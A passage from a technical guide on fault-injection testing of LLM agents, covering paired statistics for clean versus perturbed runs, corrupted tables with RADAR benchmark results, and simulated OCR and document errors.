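The log also has to show that the agent received the fault. An agent that answers from memory never sees the damaged table. In Iannillo and colleagues' tests, 12% of perturbed runs got no fault, some of them because the agent answered from memory. Such runs can make an agent look robust. Gemini-2.0-Flash called no tools in 165 of Gurram's 175 perturbed runs, and its error rate rose by only 0.6 points, from 94.9%.

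Excluding runs in which the fault never reached the agent can bias the results, because the agent's own behaviour partly determines which runs those are. When Iannillo and colleagues excluded them, the average fall in the task score grew from 60% to 67%, but the excluded runs came disproportionately from tasks that could be solved another way. The fairest approach is to report the result for all runs first, and then separately for those in which the fault reached the agent, compared with clean runs of the same tasks.

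### How much agents vary without a fault

Language models usually choose each word, or piece of a word, partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the model should always take the most likely option, so two runs on the same input ought to produce the same output.

An agent's score can change between runs even when the tasks stay the same. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested coding agents in 12 set-ups, running each ten times on the same 500 programming tasks. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the set-up. At temperature 0, the scores varied at least as much as at the usual settings.

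The variation at temperature 0 comes partly from tiny rounding differences, which depend on the hardware and on how the computer groups requests. These differences can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and every later word depends on that choice. In one pair of runs, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens (words or pieces of words), then continued "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run searched a single file and ended with a faulty repair, while the second searched a whole folder and solved the task.

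Temperature 0 can also change how well the agent performs. DeepSWE-preview, for example, solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at 0. A test should normally use the temperature the agent will use in deployment, even if that makes the results noisier.

The noise floor is how much results vary between clean runs, and it differs a lot between systems. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) describes a system that ranks possible rare diseases for 624 patients. Removing components that run after the ranking couldn't affect it, yet the share of patients with the right disease in first place moved by up to 2.4 points. *MemCode* (2026) ran its memory system for agents six times on a 1,540-question test at temperature 0, and the scores stayed within 0.84 points of one another.

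The amount of noise also depends on what the researcher measures. Across 1,140 runs in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), agents reliably chose the same tools in the same order but varied the details of their requests. A measure that counts every changed request will therefore include more noise than one that counts only changes of tool.

Finding the noise floor requires repeating some clean runs, as Mazhar and colleagues did for 20 tasks. Repeating every run can be expensive. Three runs of every combination in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) would have cost about $7,500. The researchers repeated eight of the baseline settings and nine of the 24 test conditions, and judged the other 15 conditions against the variation they had measured.

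Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many runs of their 500 tasks each agent needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, given typical variation. Detecting a 10-point difference takes one run, a 5-point difference takes two, a 2-point difference takes nine and a 1-point difference takes 36. If tasks vary independently, a score on 100 tasks varies about √5, or 2.2, times as much as a score on 500, which would raise their typical standard deviation from 1.5 points to about 3.4. A fall of 3 or 4 points between one clean and one perturbed run of 100 tasks could therefore easily be chance.

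### Comparing the pairs

In two hypothetical studies, an agent attempts each of 100 tasks twice, once with clean input and once with a fault in the input. In both studies, it gets 80 right in the clean runs and 70 in the perturbed runs.

| | Study A | Study B |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both runs | 65 | 55 |
| Lost (right only in the clean run) | 15 | 25 |
| Gained (right only in the perturbed run) | 5 | 15 |
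| Wrong in both runs | 15 | 5 |
| Exact McNemar test | p = 0.04 | p = 0.15 |
| Approximate 95% interval for the fall | 1.5 to 18.5 points | −2.2 to 22.2 points |

McNemar's test uses only the tasks with different results in the two runs. If the fault had no effect, each of these would be as likely to be a loss as a gain, like a coin toss. In study A there are 20 such tasks, and the p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5:

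p = 2 × [C(20,0) + C(20,1) + … + C(20,5)] / 2²⁰ = 2 × 21,700 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.041

Here C(20,k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks out of 20, and the leading 2 counts uneven splits in both directions. Study B corresponds to 40 coin tosses, which would split 25 to 15 or more unevenly about 15% of the time, so the same 10-point fall is much weaker evidence.

The intervals in the table come from the standard error of the fall,

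√(L + G − (L − G)² / N) / N

where L is the number of tasks lost, G the number gained and N the total. This is about 4.4 points in study A and 6.2 in study B, and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 10. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, gives both a paired test and an interval.

An ordinary test comparing 80 out of 100 with 70 out of 100 would ignore the pairing and give p ≈ 0.10 for both studies. A paper that reports only the two accuracies therefore doesn't give readers enough information to check the result.

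A fault rarely helps, so most gains are probably due to chance. Gurram found that two identical runs of GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0 were marked differently on about 15% of tasks. At that rate, two clean runs of the same 100 tasks would show seven or eight losses and about as many gains. McNemar's test allows for this as long as only the fault differs between the groups. But it doesn't show which of study A's 15 lost tasks failed because of the fault. Finding that out takes several runs of each.

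Very small tests have little chance of reaching p < 0.05. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) compares AI and human judges on at most eight clips at a time. In some comparisons, all five disagreements went in the same direction, which gives p = 0.06. Getting below 0.05 requires at least six disagreements, all in the same direction.

Another mistake is to inject faults only into tasks that the agent solved in the clean run. He and colleagues select tasks this way, which suits their question of whether agents accept a false value, but it would exaggerate a fall in accuracy. The selected tasks can only stay solved or fail, so any random variation between runs looks like harm. If an agent solves 80 of 100 tasks in one clean run and a second clean run gives different results on 15 of the 100, seven or eight of the solved tasks would fail the second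 time, and a harmless fault would seem to cause a loss of about 9%. Selecting tasks with one clean run and comparing the perturbed run with a second clean run avoids this problem.

### Several faults on the same task

Xu and colleagues gave each model 25 tasks from each benchmark, with 12 perturbations of each task. The resulting 300 pairs per benchmark are not equivalent to 300 separate tasks. A model may fail a hard task under most of the 12 perturbations, and all 12 comparisons share one clean run, so an unlucky failure in that run affects them all.

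In an extreme example, an agent solves ten tasks with clean inputs, then attempts each task ten more times with a different fault each time. It fails two of the tasks every time and always solves the other eight. Treating the 100 pairs of clean and perturbed runs as independent gives 20 losses, no gains and a p-value of about 0.000002. But only two tasks changed, and a test that treats each task as one observation gives p = 0.5.

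If there are m perturbations of each task and the correlation between results on the same task is ρ, then n pairs are worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 300 pairs, 12 perturbations per task and a correlation of 0.3, that is about 70. If the correlation is 1, it is 25, the number of tasks.

A common solution is to resample whole tasks. A program draws tasks at random, with repeats allowed, keeps all the runs of each task together and recalculates the fall in accuracy. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Gurram resampled by task because the same tasks recurred across seven models. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) also keeps together different questions about the same passage. With only a couple of dozen tasks, even this interval is rough.

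Testing many operators also makes false alarms more likely. If 12 harmless faults each have an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 46%. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* uses Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. If study A's p-value of 0.041 were the smallest of 12, the correction would raise it to 0.49.

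### A checklist for someone else's study

- Where did the fault go in, and could the agent reach an intact copy? A good recovery rate with the original file available says little about an agent that only gets the parsed text.
- Did the researchers work out the right answer again after adding the fault? If they give only one accuracy figure, check how they marked "I can't tell".
- What did the marking? If it was a language model, look for a comparison with exact checks, at least on a sample.
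- Did the clean inputs go through the same software as the damaged ones?
- Were the model version, prompts, tools, time limits and retry rules the same, and did the two sets of runs take place over the same period?
- Does the log show that the fault reached the agent, and what happened to the runs in which it didn't?
- How much do two clean runs differ? Without repeats, a difference of a few points is weak evidence.
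- Does the study report tasks lost and gained, or only two percentages?
- How many different tasks are there, as opposed to runs? The intervals should treat all runs of a task as a group.
- How many operators did the researchers try? They should report the ones that had no effect, and correct for the number of tests.

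## Corrupting tables

An invented company has three divisions, with revenue in millions of dollars. Someone asks an agent which division grew fastest.

| Division | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| North | 40 | 50 |
| South | 80 | 92 |
| West | 20 | 27 |

North grew by 25%, South by 15% and West by 35%, so the right answer is West. The agent gets the table as a parsed copy, such as a CSV file (plain text with commas between the cells), rather than as a picture or in a markup language.

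An operator can damage the table's structure, putting a value in the wrong row or under the wrong label. It can also damage a cell's content, or change what the cells mean while leaving them looking normal. The third column below gives the answer an agent gets when it calculates growth from the damaged table without noticing the damage.

| Group | Fault | Answer | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
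| Structure | Swap the two year labels | South, at −13% | Every division shrinks |
| Structure | Move the 2025 figures up one row | North, at 130% | West has a blank, and 50 replaces the label "2025" |
| Structure | Promote a footnote to the header | West, at 35% | The year labels sit among the revenue figures |
| Content | Delete the 27 | North, at 25% | The gap |
| Content | Replace 27 with the placeholder −1 | North, at 25% | Revenue can't normally be negative |
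| Content | Replace 27 with 27,000 | West, at 134,900% | The absurd growth rate |
| Content | Write 27 as "27*" | None, or North | An error message, or text in a column of numbers |
| Content | Multiply 27 by 0.9 | North, at 25% | 24.3 is the only figure with a decimal |
| Content | Repeat the West row | West, at 35% | Two identical rows |
| Meaning | Convert 27 to euros and keep the dollar label | North, at 25% | The original report |
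| Meaning | Add a correct growth column, then change 27 to 24.3 | West or North | 24.3 is only 21.5% more than 20 |
| Meaning | Cite South's cell as the source of West's 27 | West, at 35% | Looking up the cell |

### Structure

Mazhar and colleagues describe all three structural operators. Swapping the year labels exactly reverses the growth ranking, so the slowest grower always ranks first. West's revenue, for example, grew by a factor of 1.35, so after the swap it seems to shrink to 1/1.35 of its size. An agent might find a question about growth odd when total revenue in the swapped table falls from 169 million to 140 million. The column order is a weak clue, since many annual reports put the latest year first.

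The effect of a shift depends on its direction. If the 2025 figures move down a row instead of up, South falls from 80 to 50 and West rises from 20 to 92. The agent then correctly answers West but gives the wrong growth rate, 360%. A grader that checks only the division's name would miss this error, so it is better to ask for the growth rate as well.

Whether a fault in a table causes a wrong answer depends on the question. When a footnote is promoted to the header row, the real header becomes a row of data. The growth ranking doesn't change, but a program that adds up the columns may count the years 2024 and 2025 as revenue and calculate that the company grew by 1.4% instead of 20.7%.

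Moving a whole column together with its label preserves the meaning of every value, so it is not a fault. Wolff and Hulsebos (2025) shuffled columns this way in *How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?* and tested two small language models. Accuracy still fell by 2 to 11 points, depending on the model and the kind of question.

### Content

Writing 27 as "27*" should cause an obvious failure, because Python can't subtract a number from text. But a common fix is to convert the column to numbers and turn anything unreadable into a blank. West then drops out of the comparison and North wins, so the agent's repair has turned a visible error into a silent one. Stripping the asterisk instead does no harm, because it keeps the value. The same goes for other mixed formats, such as "$27m".

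Numeric noise is harder to notice, but it often doesn't change the answer. Of the 12 ways to raise or lower one of the six figures by 10%, only four change the answer, and all four make North the winner. If only West's 2025 figure changes, it has to fall below 25, a cut of about 7.4%, for West to lose. A severity scale based only on the size of the noise doesn't show which changes affect the answer, so researchers should also record whether each perturbation changes the calculated answer.

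The 27,000, by contrast, is a huge error that still leaves West in first place. Putting 92,000 in South's row would be a better test, because an agent that missed the outlier would then give the wrong answer.

A repeated row wouldn't change West's growth rate, but it would add 27 million to the company's total revenue. When Wolff and Hulsebos repeated rows at random, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 fell from 41% to 20% on sums and from 36% to 17% on averages. Qwen2.5 held steady on sums but fell from 36% to 20% on averages. The models mentioned duplicates in only 6% to 27% of their answers, but missing values in 44% to 60%. These are small, old models working without code, so the exact figures matter less than the contrast between duplicates and missing values. A missing value is visible in a single cell, but finding a duplicate means comparing rows, and two identical rows might also be two real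 orders for the same product.

### Meaning

At a rate of 0.9 euros to the dollar, West's 27 million dollars becomes 24.3 million euros. Numeric noise produced the same figure, so an agent that sees only the table can't tell the two faults apart. Operators are named after the cause of an error, which the agent may have no way to know. If the operator converts both of West's figures, the growth rate stays at 35% and only comparisons of size are wrong.

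Contradictory values at least show that something is wrong. If a table gives West's growth as 35% but its revenue goes from 20 to 24.3, one of the three numbers must be wrong, though the row alone doesn't show which. A 2025 total of 169 would show that 24.3 is the error, because subtracting the other regions' 50 and 92 leaves 27, which is 35% more than 20. Adding or removing a total is a simple way to control how much help the agent has.

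Mazhar and colleagues leave the table intact but change the record of where a value came from, for example from cell B13 to B12. The answer can still be right, so a test that grades only answers will miss this fault. The wrong reference matters when a person checks the source or a later step reads the cell again.

Tables can have many other faults. *TabClean* (2026), which describes a system that writes programs to clean tables, lists ten kinds of error, including truncated entries and fields that have run together. The list is not meant to be complete.

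### How RADAR builds a test

Most of the faults above have more than one defensible repair, so the right answer isn't obvious. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) deal with this in *RADAR*, a benchmark of questions about damaged tables, by writing each repair at the same time as the fault.

1. Twelve data-science experts chose public tables, such as taxi trips and nurses' salaries, with at least 500 rows. They removed any existing errors and wrote questions about them. This produced 53 tasks from 27 tables.
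2. For each task, experts wrote a program f that calculates the answer from a table.
3. They also wrote a separate program g for each type of fault that suited the task, 260 in all. Given a clean table T and a question Q, it returns two tables:

 g(T, Q) = (Tₚ, Tᵣ)

Tₚ is the perturbed table, and Tᵣ is the recovered table that a careful analyst should end up with after dealing with the fault. The model sees only Tₚ, but the correct answer is f(Q, Tᵣ). Each fault has to affect the result, so calculating directly from Tₚ should give a wrong answer or an error.

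RADAR's five fault types are missing values, bad values (placeholders and impossible entries, such as −1, 9999 or "TEST"), outliers, inconsistent formats and logical contradictions. None of them is structural, so it doesn't test what happens when a parser swaps two labels. Each perturbation changes at least one row or cell but no more than 10% of the rows, to keep most of the table trustworthy. The revenue table would be too small for this limit because it has only three rows.

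The programs work on tables of any length, so Gu and colleagues could make many versions of each task. They used four lengths, three widths and up to six conditions (clean and the five faults). Some combinations weren't possible, which left 2,980 test cases.

The recovered table can differ from the clean one. Suppose g deletes West's 27. If the table has a total, an analyst can restore the 27, and the answer is West. Without a total, the recovered table leaves West out, and the answer is North, even though West grew fastest. Marking against the recovered table is simple, but an agent loses the point if it gives the more careful reply that the answer can't be determined.

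Wolff and Hulsebos counted the missing value as 0, which is a worse rule. For a sum, this is the same as leaving the value out. For the average revenue in 2025, it gives 47.3 million, while the two known values average 71 million and the true average is 56.3 million. An agent that sensibly averages the known values would be marked wrong.

### Results on 2025 models

Gu and colleagues tested nine models on 313 of the tables, each with ten columns and about 8,000 tokens. The models worked either by reasoning in text or as agents that could run Python code for up to five steps. In both cases, the prompt included descriptions and examples of all five types of fault, with instructions to correct bad data where reasonably possible and otherwise discard the row. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the agents.

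| Model, with code | Clean | Missing | Bad values | Outliers | Formats | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 100 | 50.9 | 54.7 | 83.3 | 79.2 | 41.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.1 | 37.7 | 41.5 | 60.4 | 73.6 | 30.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.9 | 73.6 | 54.7 | 64.6 | 73.6 | 44.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9 | 39.6 | 47.2 | 64.6 | 64.2 | 48.2 |

OpenAI's o4-mini got every clean table right but only 41.1% of those with contradictions, and none of the nine models reached 50% on contradictions. Scores on clean tables were again a poor predictor of scores on corrupted ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than o4-mini on clean tables but much better when values were missing. Small differences mean little because there are only about 50 tables of each kind, so one table changes a score by about two points.

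These scores probably overstate how often agents fail on ordinary tables. The instructions asked the experts to write tasks that leading models would get wrong once the data was damaged. The task design therefore used some feedback about what makes models fail, which is a feature of attacks rather than fault tests. This may have affected the results for contradictions most, because the experts had to suggest a contradiction for each table.

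Using code helped a lot with arithmetic. It raised o4-mini's score on clean tables from 83.0% to 100% and kept agents' scores fairly steady on larger tables, where the scores of models without code fell almost to zero. It helped much less with noticing errors. On tables with missing values, o4-mini scored 49.1% without code and 50.9% with it, and on tables with bad values its score fell slightly when it used code.

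Whether code helped also depended on the type of repair. Gu and colleagues distinguished between 102 tables where the model had to work out a value from other cells and 105 where it had to drop a row.

| Model | Working out a value: text → code | Dropping a row: text → code |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 47.6% → 44.8% | 49.0% → 67.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.9% → 31.4% | 26.5% → 66.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.5% → 56.2% | 47.1% → 62.4% |
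| o3-mini | 31.4% → 35.6% | 25.8% → 37.3% |

The likely reason is that dropping rows is a standard operation. One line of Python removes every row with a blank from any table, and another removes negative prices. Working out a value means finding a relationship that holds in that particular table, such as that body mass index is weight divided by height squared, or that the divisions add up to the total. Python can do the calculation, but the agent has to find the relationship first. Gu and colleagues saw agents run routine clean-up code without identifying what was wrong. An agent that drops every suspicious row will be right whenever dropping is the expected repair, so part of the gain may come from habit rather than judgement. In the revenue table, an agent with this habit deletes West even when it could work out the 27 from the total.

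### Newer models and agents

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, tested five newer models on the same 313 tables. With code, the overall scores, which include the clean tables, ranged from 32.6% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 59.7% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. None of the five beat o4-mini, whose 2025 scores work out at about 68% overall. However, all five are cheaper models, and the DeepSeek model ran with its thinking mode off, whereas o4-mini ran at high reasoning effort, so the comparison doesn't show that progress has stopped. The strongest models of 2026, which this study doesn't include, may do far better on these tables.

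The study also tests why the models fail. Human reviewers took 154 of the damaged tables and marked the errors that mattered to the question. Three models then answered from the damaged table, from a copy with the errors marked, and from a copy the reviewers had repaired.

| Model, with code | Damaged | Errors marked | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 46.8% | 56.5% | 98.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 25.3% | 33.8% | 92.9% |
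| GPT-5 Mini | 47.4% | 58.4% | 97.4% |

Marking the errors raised accuracy by 8 to 11 points, a gain that could be due to chance. Repairing them added another 39 to 59 points. The agents could do the calculations almost perfectly, and in the marked tables the errors were already identified, so most of the difficulty was in deciding what to do about them. Some of the gap between marked and repaired tables may instead reflect disagreement about the right repair, because the reviewers checked their repairs against RADAR's answers, and an agent that chose a different reasonable repair would be scored as wrong.

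The review also suggests that not every RADAR fault does damage. In 13 of the 154 tables, the reviewers found no verifiable error that affected the answer. Those 13 tables went into the repaired set with their relevant cells unchanged, yet Qwen Plus got only three of the 154 repaired tables wrong. It therefore answered at least ten of the 13 correctly.

The position of an error affects whether a model finds it. Zhang and colleagues moved the damaged rows in 60 tables without changing any values, and asked models to list the rows with relevant errors. Without code, GPT-5 Mini found all the damaged rows 43.9% of the time when they were near the top of the table and 60.6% of the time when they were near the bottom. Models also did worse when the damaged rows were spread out. With code, the differences were smaller and could be due to chance. An operator that always damages the first few rows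 could make a model look worse than one that picks rows at random, so testers should damage the same rows for every model and report how they chose them.

Other recent tests use messy data without a matched clean version, or look for errors that nobody injected. In *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026), researchers built databases to resemble the dirty, duplicated and inconsistently formatted data they had seen in companies. The best agent answered 57% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. This score doesn't separate the effect of dirty data from the difficulty of the questions. The researchers traced 90% of wrong answers to poor planning or faulty code rather than to choosing the wrong data.

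*Fail Loudly* (2026) examined failed runs on three data-analysis benchmarks and counted silent errors, such as selecting the wrong rows or making up data. Among the runs that produced a substantive answer, 41.8% had a silent error with DS-STAR, an existing agent, and 28.1% with a new system called RADAR (unrelated to the benchmark of that name). These agents made many of the mistakes that perturbation tests are designed to detect, even though no faults had been injected.

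### Where real errors occur

A realistic value in an unrealistic place can still make a misleading test. Chandler, Jäger and colleagues (2026), in *CURED*, describe an error in a table by its type, rate and mechanism. The type is what happens to the cell, such as multiplying by ten to imitate a wrong unit, or typing "j" for the neighbouring "h". The rate is the share of cells with errors. The mechanism determines which cells those are, and there are three possibilities:

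- The errors fall completely at random, whatever the data.
- They depend on another column. For example, one regional office might often leave out the revenue.
- They depend on the column itself. For example, managers might leave out revenue when it is low.

The free Python package tab-err lets researchers set the mechanism, type and rate of errors separately, so they can change the mechanism while keeping the type and rate the same.

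Gaps in real tables seem to be mostly systematic. In *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined 398 public census tables with more than 1,100 incomplete columns. For each of these columns, they used the other values in each row to predict which cells were empty. The predictions had an F1 score above 0.9 in 91% of the columns. F1 combines the share of predicted gaps that are real with the share of real gaps that were predicted, and a perfect score is 1.

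The F1 score may make the pattern look somewhat stronger than it is. If a column is 90% empty, guessing "empty" every time gives an F1 of about 0.95. Some of the gaps are probably not errors, since a census table would list no occupation for a small child. Both points still count against blanking random cells, because an empty cell that should be empty needs no repair, and a column that is almost all gaps is a different problem from one with only a few.

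The mechanism that decides which values go missing can change the answer as well as the difficulty. Suppose a company has 20 shops. Five small ones grew by 35% and 15 large ones by 15%, so the average growth is 20%. If an operator blanks four shops at random and the agent drops them, the average will probably stay close to 20%. But if small shops tend to report late, all four missing values might belong to small shops. Dropping those rows gives an average of 16.25%, and nothing in the calculation looks wrong. Random blanks would make this agent look more reliable than it is. RADAR's scheme might not catch the problem. If the missing values can't be worked out, its recovered table also omits those four shops, so 16.25% would count as correct.

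To imitate systematic errors, Zhu, Xu and colleagues draw a graph showing which columns affect errors in others. Each affected column has a rule that changes its value only in rows that meet a condition. In one example, the wage is more likely to be missing for people who pay their own medical bills. Their system then searches for the rules that most harm a machine-learning program, and damaging about 5% of the data severely reduced performance. The search makes this an attack, but a fault test could use the same kind of rule without the search.

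Another option is to learn the pattern from real errors. *Towards Practical Benchmarking of Data Cleaning Techniques* (2025) trains a language model to add errors that follow the relationships between a table's rows and columns. This could produce combinations of errors that nobody would think to write by hand, but it gives the researcher less control over what changes between two versions of a table.

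A company testing its own agent can most simply use its own old tables. If the gaps in them are mostly in late-reporting shops, the test should blank cells for those shops. The company can also run the same tasks with the same number of cells blanked at random. If the agent's scores clearly differ between the two versions, a published result based on random blanks will be a poor guide to how the agent will do on the company's data.

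## Adding OCR noise and other document errors

If an OCR program reads the 8 as a 3 in the invoice line "Total due: 1,850.00 by 15 March", the agent gets an ordinary-looking line with the wrong amount. A researcher can produce errors like this by changing characters in a correct copy of the text, or by degrading an image of the page and running an OCR program on it.

### Two ways to make OCR noise

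A program can add OCR errors to a correct copy of the text using a table of likely confusions, such as 3 for 8 or l for 1. It goes through the characters, decides at random where to make an error, and looks up the replacement. *Advancing Post-OCR Correction* (Guan and Greene, 2024) relies on an earlier finding that OCR programs make substitutions, deletions and insertions in a ratio of about 5:1:1. For a target error rate of 7%, its program would replace each character with a probability of 5%, delete it with a probability of 1%, and add a stray character in each gap with a probability of 1%.

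The character confusions can come from published lists. According to *Improving OCR Accuracy Through Multi-Classifier Verification of Visually Similar Characters* (2026), OCR often read capital I as 1, l or |, and capital O as 0, o, D or @. Guan and Greene instead calculate a table by drawing each character in a range of fonts and using image-matching software to score how alike each pair looks. Another option is to run OCR on pages with known text and count the mistakes. This gives a table of error probabilities for that particular program and those pages, and doubling every probability doubles the expected error rate.

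A table of single-character swaps leaves out errors in which an OCR program merges "rn" into "m" or splits "m" into "iii". *Statistical Learning for OCR Text Correction* (2016) reports that these errors make up a significant fraction of the total. The table also misses the clusters of errors that a smudge causes. *Scrambled text* (2024) corrupts clean text with a Markov process, in which each step depends on the state before it, and this can produce clusters.

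For the image method, Guan and Greene turn clean text into pictures, rotate them by up to 5 degrees, add specks, thicken or thin the strokes, reduce the resolution by up to half and run OCR on the result. This produces real OCR errors, including merged letters, but the researcher can't choose which ones appear. To test how an agent handles a wrong invoice amount, a researcher may have to degrade the invoice dozens of times before OCR misreads an 8 as a 3. Keeping only the versions with that error is legitimate, because the selection depends on the text and not on the agent's answers, but the results then apply only to invoices with a wrong amount.

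| | Confusion table | Degraded image and real OCR |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The researcher picks the character and its replacement | The researcher picks the damage to the page, but not the errors that follow |
| Cost | Almost nothing, given a correct text | Page images and an OCR run for every version, plus a correct text for comparison |
| Realism | Only as good as the table, and usually without merged letters or clusters | Real OCR errors, though the damage to the page may be unrealistic |
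| Suits | Testing the response to one known error | Estimating how the OCR program and the agent cope together with bad scans |

In the image method, the errors depend heavily on the choice of OCR program. *Compact Multimodal Language Models as Robust OCR Alternatives* (2025) compared error rates on noisy clinical reports. Tesseract's errors increased with blur and uneven lighting, docTR's with rotation, and Surya's with text showing through from the back of the page. PaddleOCR's errors were only weakly related to any of these. A test should therefore use the OCR program the agent will depend on, since another program may produce the wrong kind of noise.

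Vision-language models make different mistakes from traditional OCR programs. *Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (Nguyen and Zang, 2026) compares seven systems in 16 languages. EasyOCR, a traditional program, read "by" as "bv", while a vision-language model read "had" as "has". In the languages where the researchers could count real words, the general-purpose vision-language models' letter errors almost always produced real words more often than random letter errors would. The traditional programs' errors did so at close to the random rate. Swapping in lookalike characters from a table imitates the traditional programs' errors. If a vision-language model does the transcription, the operator should also replace some words with other real words that fit the sentence.

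Even with real OCR, the damage to the page has to be realistic. One approach is to choose distortions that produce OCR results similar to those from real scans. *Upcycle Your OCR* (2018) considered 38,400 combinations of distortion settings and kept seven, based on how closely the spread of OCR accuracy matched that on its real test pages. Matching accuracy makes the amount of error realistic, but not necessarily the types of error.

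Without such a match, artificial damage can be much too mild. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) scores parsers on clean, digitally degraded and real-world pages. For seven of them, digital damage did anything from raising the score by 1.4 points to lowering it by 6.4, while real-world pages lowered it by 7.7 to 23.1 points. The ranking also changed on real-world pages, where dots.ocr scored 1.4 points below MonkeyOCRv2-B-Parsing, despite leading it by 14 points on clean pages and 8.5 on digitally degraded ones. Harsher digital damage might have come closer to the real-world results, but real pages would still be needed to determine how harsh to make it.

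### Character error rate

The usual measure of OCR noise is the character error rate (CER):

CER = (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted characters in the smallest set of changes that turns the correct text into the OCR output. N is the number of characters in the correct text, including spaces. The invoice line has 31 characters and six words.

| OCR output | Wrong characters | CER | Wrong words | Effect |
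|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total due: 1,350.00 by 15 March | 1 | 3.2% | 1 of 6 | The payment falls by 500 |
| Tota1 duc: 1,850.00 hy 15 Marcb | 4 | 12.9% | 4 of 6 | The amount and date are intact |

The second line has four times the CER of the first, but its typos do no harm to a reader who can work out the intended words. Counting wrong words instead of characters ranks the lines in the same misleading order. Only eight of the 31 characters are digits, so a single randomly placed error would hit a digit about a quarter of the time. Two sets of documents with the same CER can therefore contain very different numbers of wrong amounts.

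CER can go above 100%. An example in *Multimodal LLMs Do Not Compose Skills Optimally Across Modalities* (2025) compares "hello" with "hello world". If "hello" is correct, the output has six extra characters, including the space, and the CER is 120%. A few outputs with a lot of invented text can dominate the average CER, so the median is worth reporting too.

Many benchmarks calculate a normalised CER, which ignores spaces, punctuation and often capital letters. This is sensible for prose, but it can hide large errors in amounts of money. Without punctuation, 1,850.00 and 185,000 both become 185000, so a hundredfold error isn't counted.

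Nguyen and Zang replace the error count in the CER formula with a sum of weights. A language model weights each error from 0 to 1 by how hard it would be for a reader to notice and repair. An obvious non-word such as "strategicallv" gets about 0.25, and an error that reads perfectly but is false gets 1. With those weights, the misread 8 would score 1/31, or 3.2%, and the four typos together would score the same (4 × 0.25/31). In this example, weighting stops the typos from scoring worse than the wrong payment, but it still doesn't rank the wrong payment as the more serious error.

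The weights work better for finding the worst errors than for scoring a page. The researchers asked readers of English, Vietnamese and Chinese to rate single errors, then sorted the errors by weight. The top tenth contained 81% to 92% as much damage as the top tenth by readers' ratings, compared with 29% to 55% when they sorted by each error's contribution to CER. For whole transcriptions, normalised CER agreed with readers about as well as the weighted version or better, and the researchers recommend normalised CER for scoring them. The readers used the same scale as the model, so these results don't show that the weights predict an agent's mistakes.

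CER is still a convenient way to set the overall amount of noise in an agent test, but the researcher should also record whether each value that the answer depends on has survived. On the invoice, those values are the amount and the date.

### Errors that change the meaning

Other parts of the invented invoice can also be corrupted. The supplier is called Café Noir, and the invoice states that the total excludes 20% tax. It lists late fees under two headings, 80.00 for 2025 invoices and 50.00 for 2026 invoices. Someone asks an agent how much the customer owes on this 2026 invoice if they pay on 20 March. The correct answer is 2,270, which is the total of 2,220 with tax plus the late fee of 50.

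Mazhar and colleagues apply operators like the following to the extracted text. The third column gives the answer an agent would reach if it treated the damaged text as correct.

| Fault | Change | Answer | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding error | "Café" becomes "CafÃ©" | 2,270 | The odd characters |
| Altered date | "15 March" becomes "25 March" | 2,220 | The original page |
| Missing qualifier | The sentence about tax disappears | 1,900 | The original page, or other invoices from Café Noir |
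| Reordered paragraphs | The two late fees change places | 2,300 | The original page |
| Truncation | The text stops after the sentence about tax | 2,220 | The length of the original |
| False snippet | A new sentence waives late fees in March | 2,220 | The original page |
| Wrong page reference | The record gives page 2 as the source of the total, instead of page 1 | 2,270 | Looking up the page |

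The encoding error happens when a program reads text in UTF-8, the most common way to store characters, as if it were in an older format. It is reversible, because "Ã©" always stands for "é". Some programs instead replace any character they can't handle with a question mark, so "Caf?" no longer shows which letter was there. Neither error affects the payment, but both could matter if the agent had to find Café Noir in a list of approved suppliers.

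Mazhar and colleagues alter numbers by a controlled factor, which is a poor imitation of OCR errors. Raising 1,850 by 10% gives 2,035, and an OCR program would have to misread all four digits to produce that number. Changing numbers by a factor better imitates a typing mistake or a figure from the wrong version of a document.

The missing qualifier raises the same scoring problem as the misread bonus threshold. The right answer is 2,270 if the agent can open the page and 1,900 if it has only the extracted text.

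Reordering paragraphs often doesn't change a document's meaning, because many paragraphs make sense in any order. To have an effect, reordering has to move text whose meaning depends on its position, such as a fee listed under a heading. Mazhar and colleagues include a realistic alternative to moving paragraphs, which imitates a parser that reads a two-column page in the wrong order.

The difficulty of a truncation test depends on where the text is cut. Text that ends mid-word is obviously incomplete, but an invoice that ends after the sentence about tax looks whole. Cutting every document after a fixed number of characters produces both kinds, so the log should record where each document was cut.

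A false snippet is the only one of these faults that adds information. It can occur by accident, though it can look more like forgery. In *Compact Multimodal Language Models as Robust OCR Alternatives*, the multimodal models tended to transcribe text from another document when part of it was visible behind a clinical report. An operator could imitate this by inserting a sentence from a different invoice.

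### When a parser drops a line

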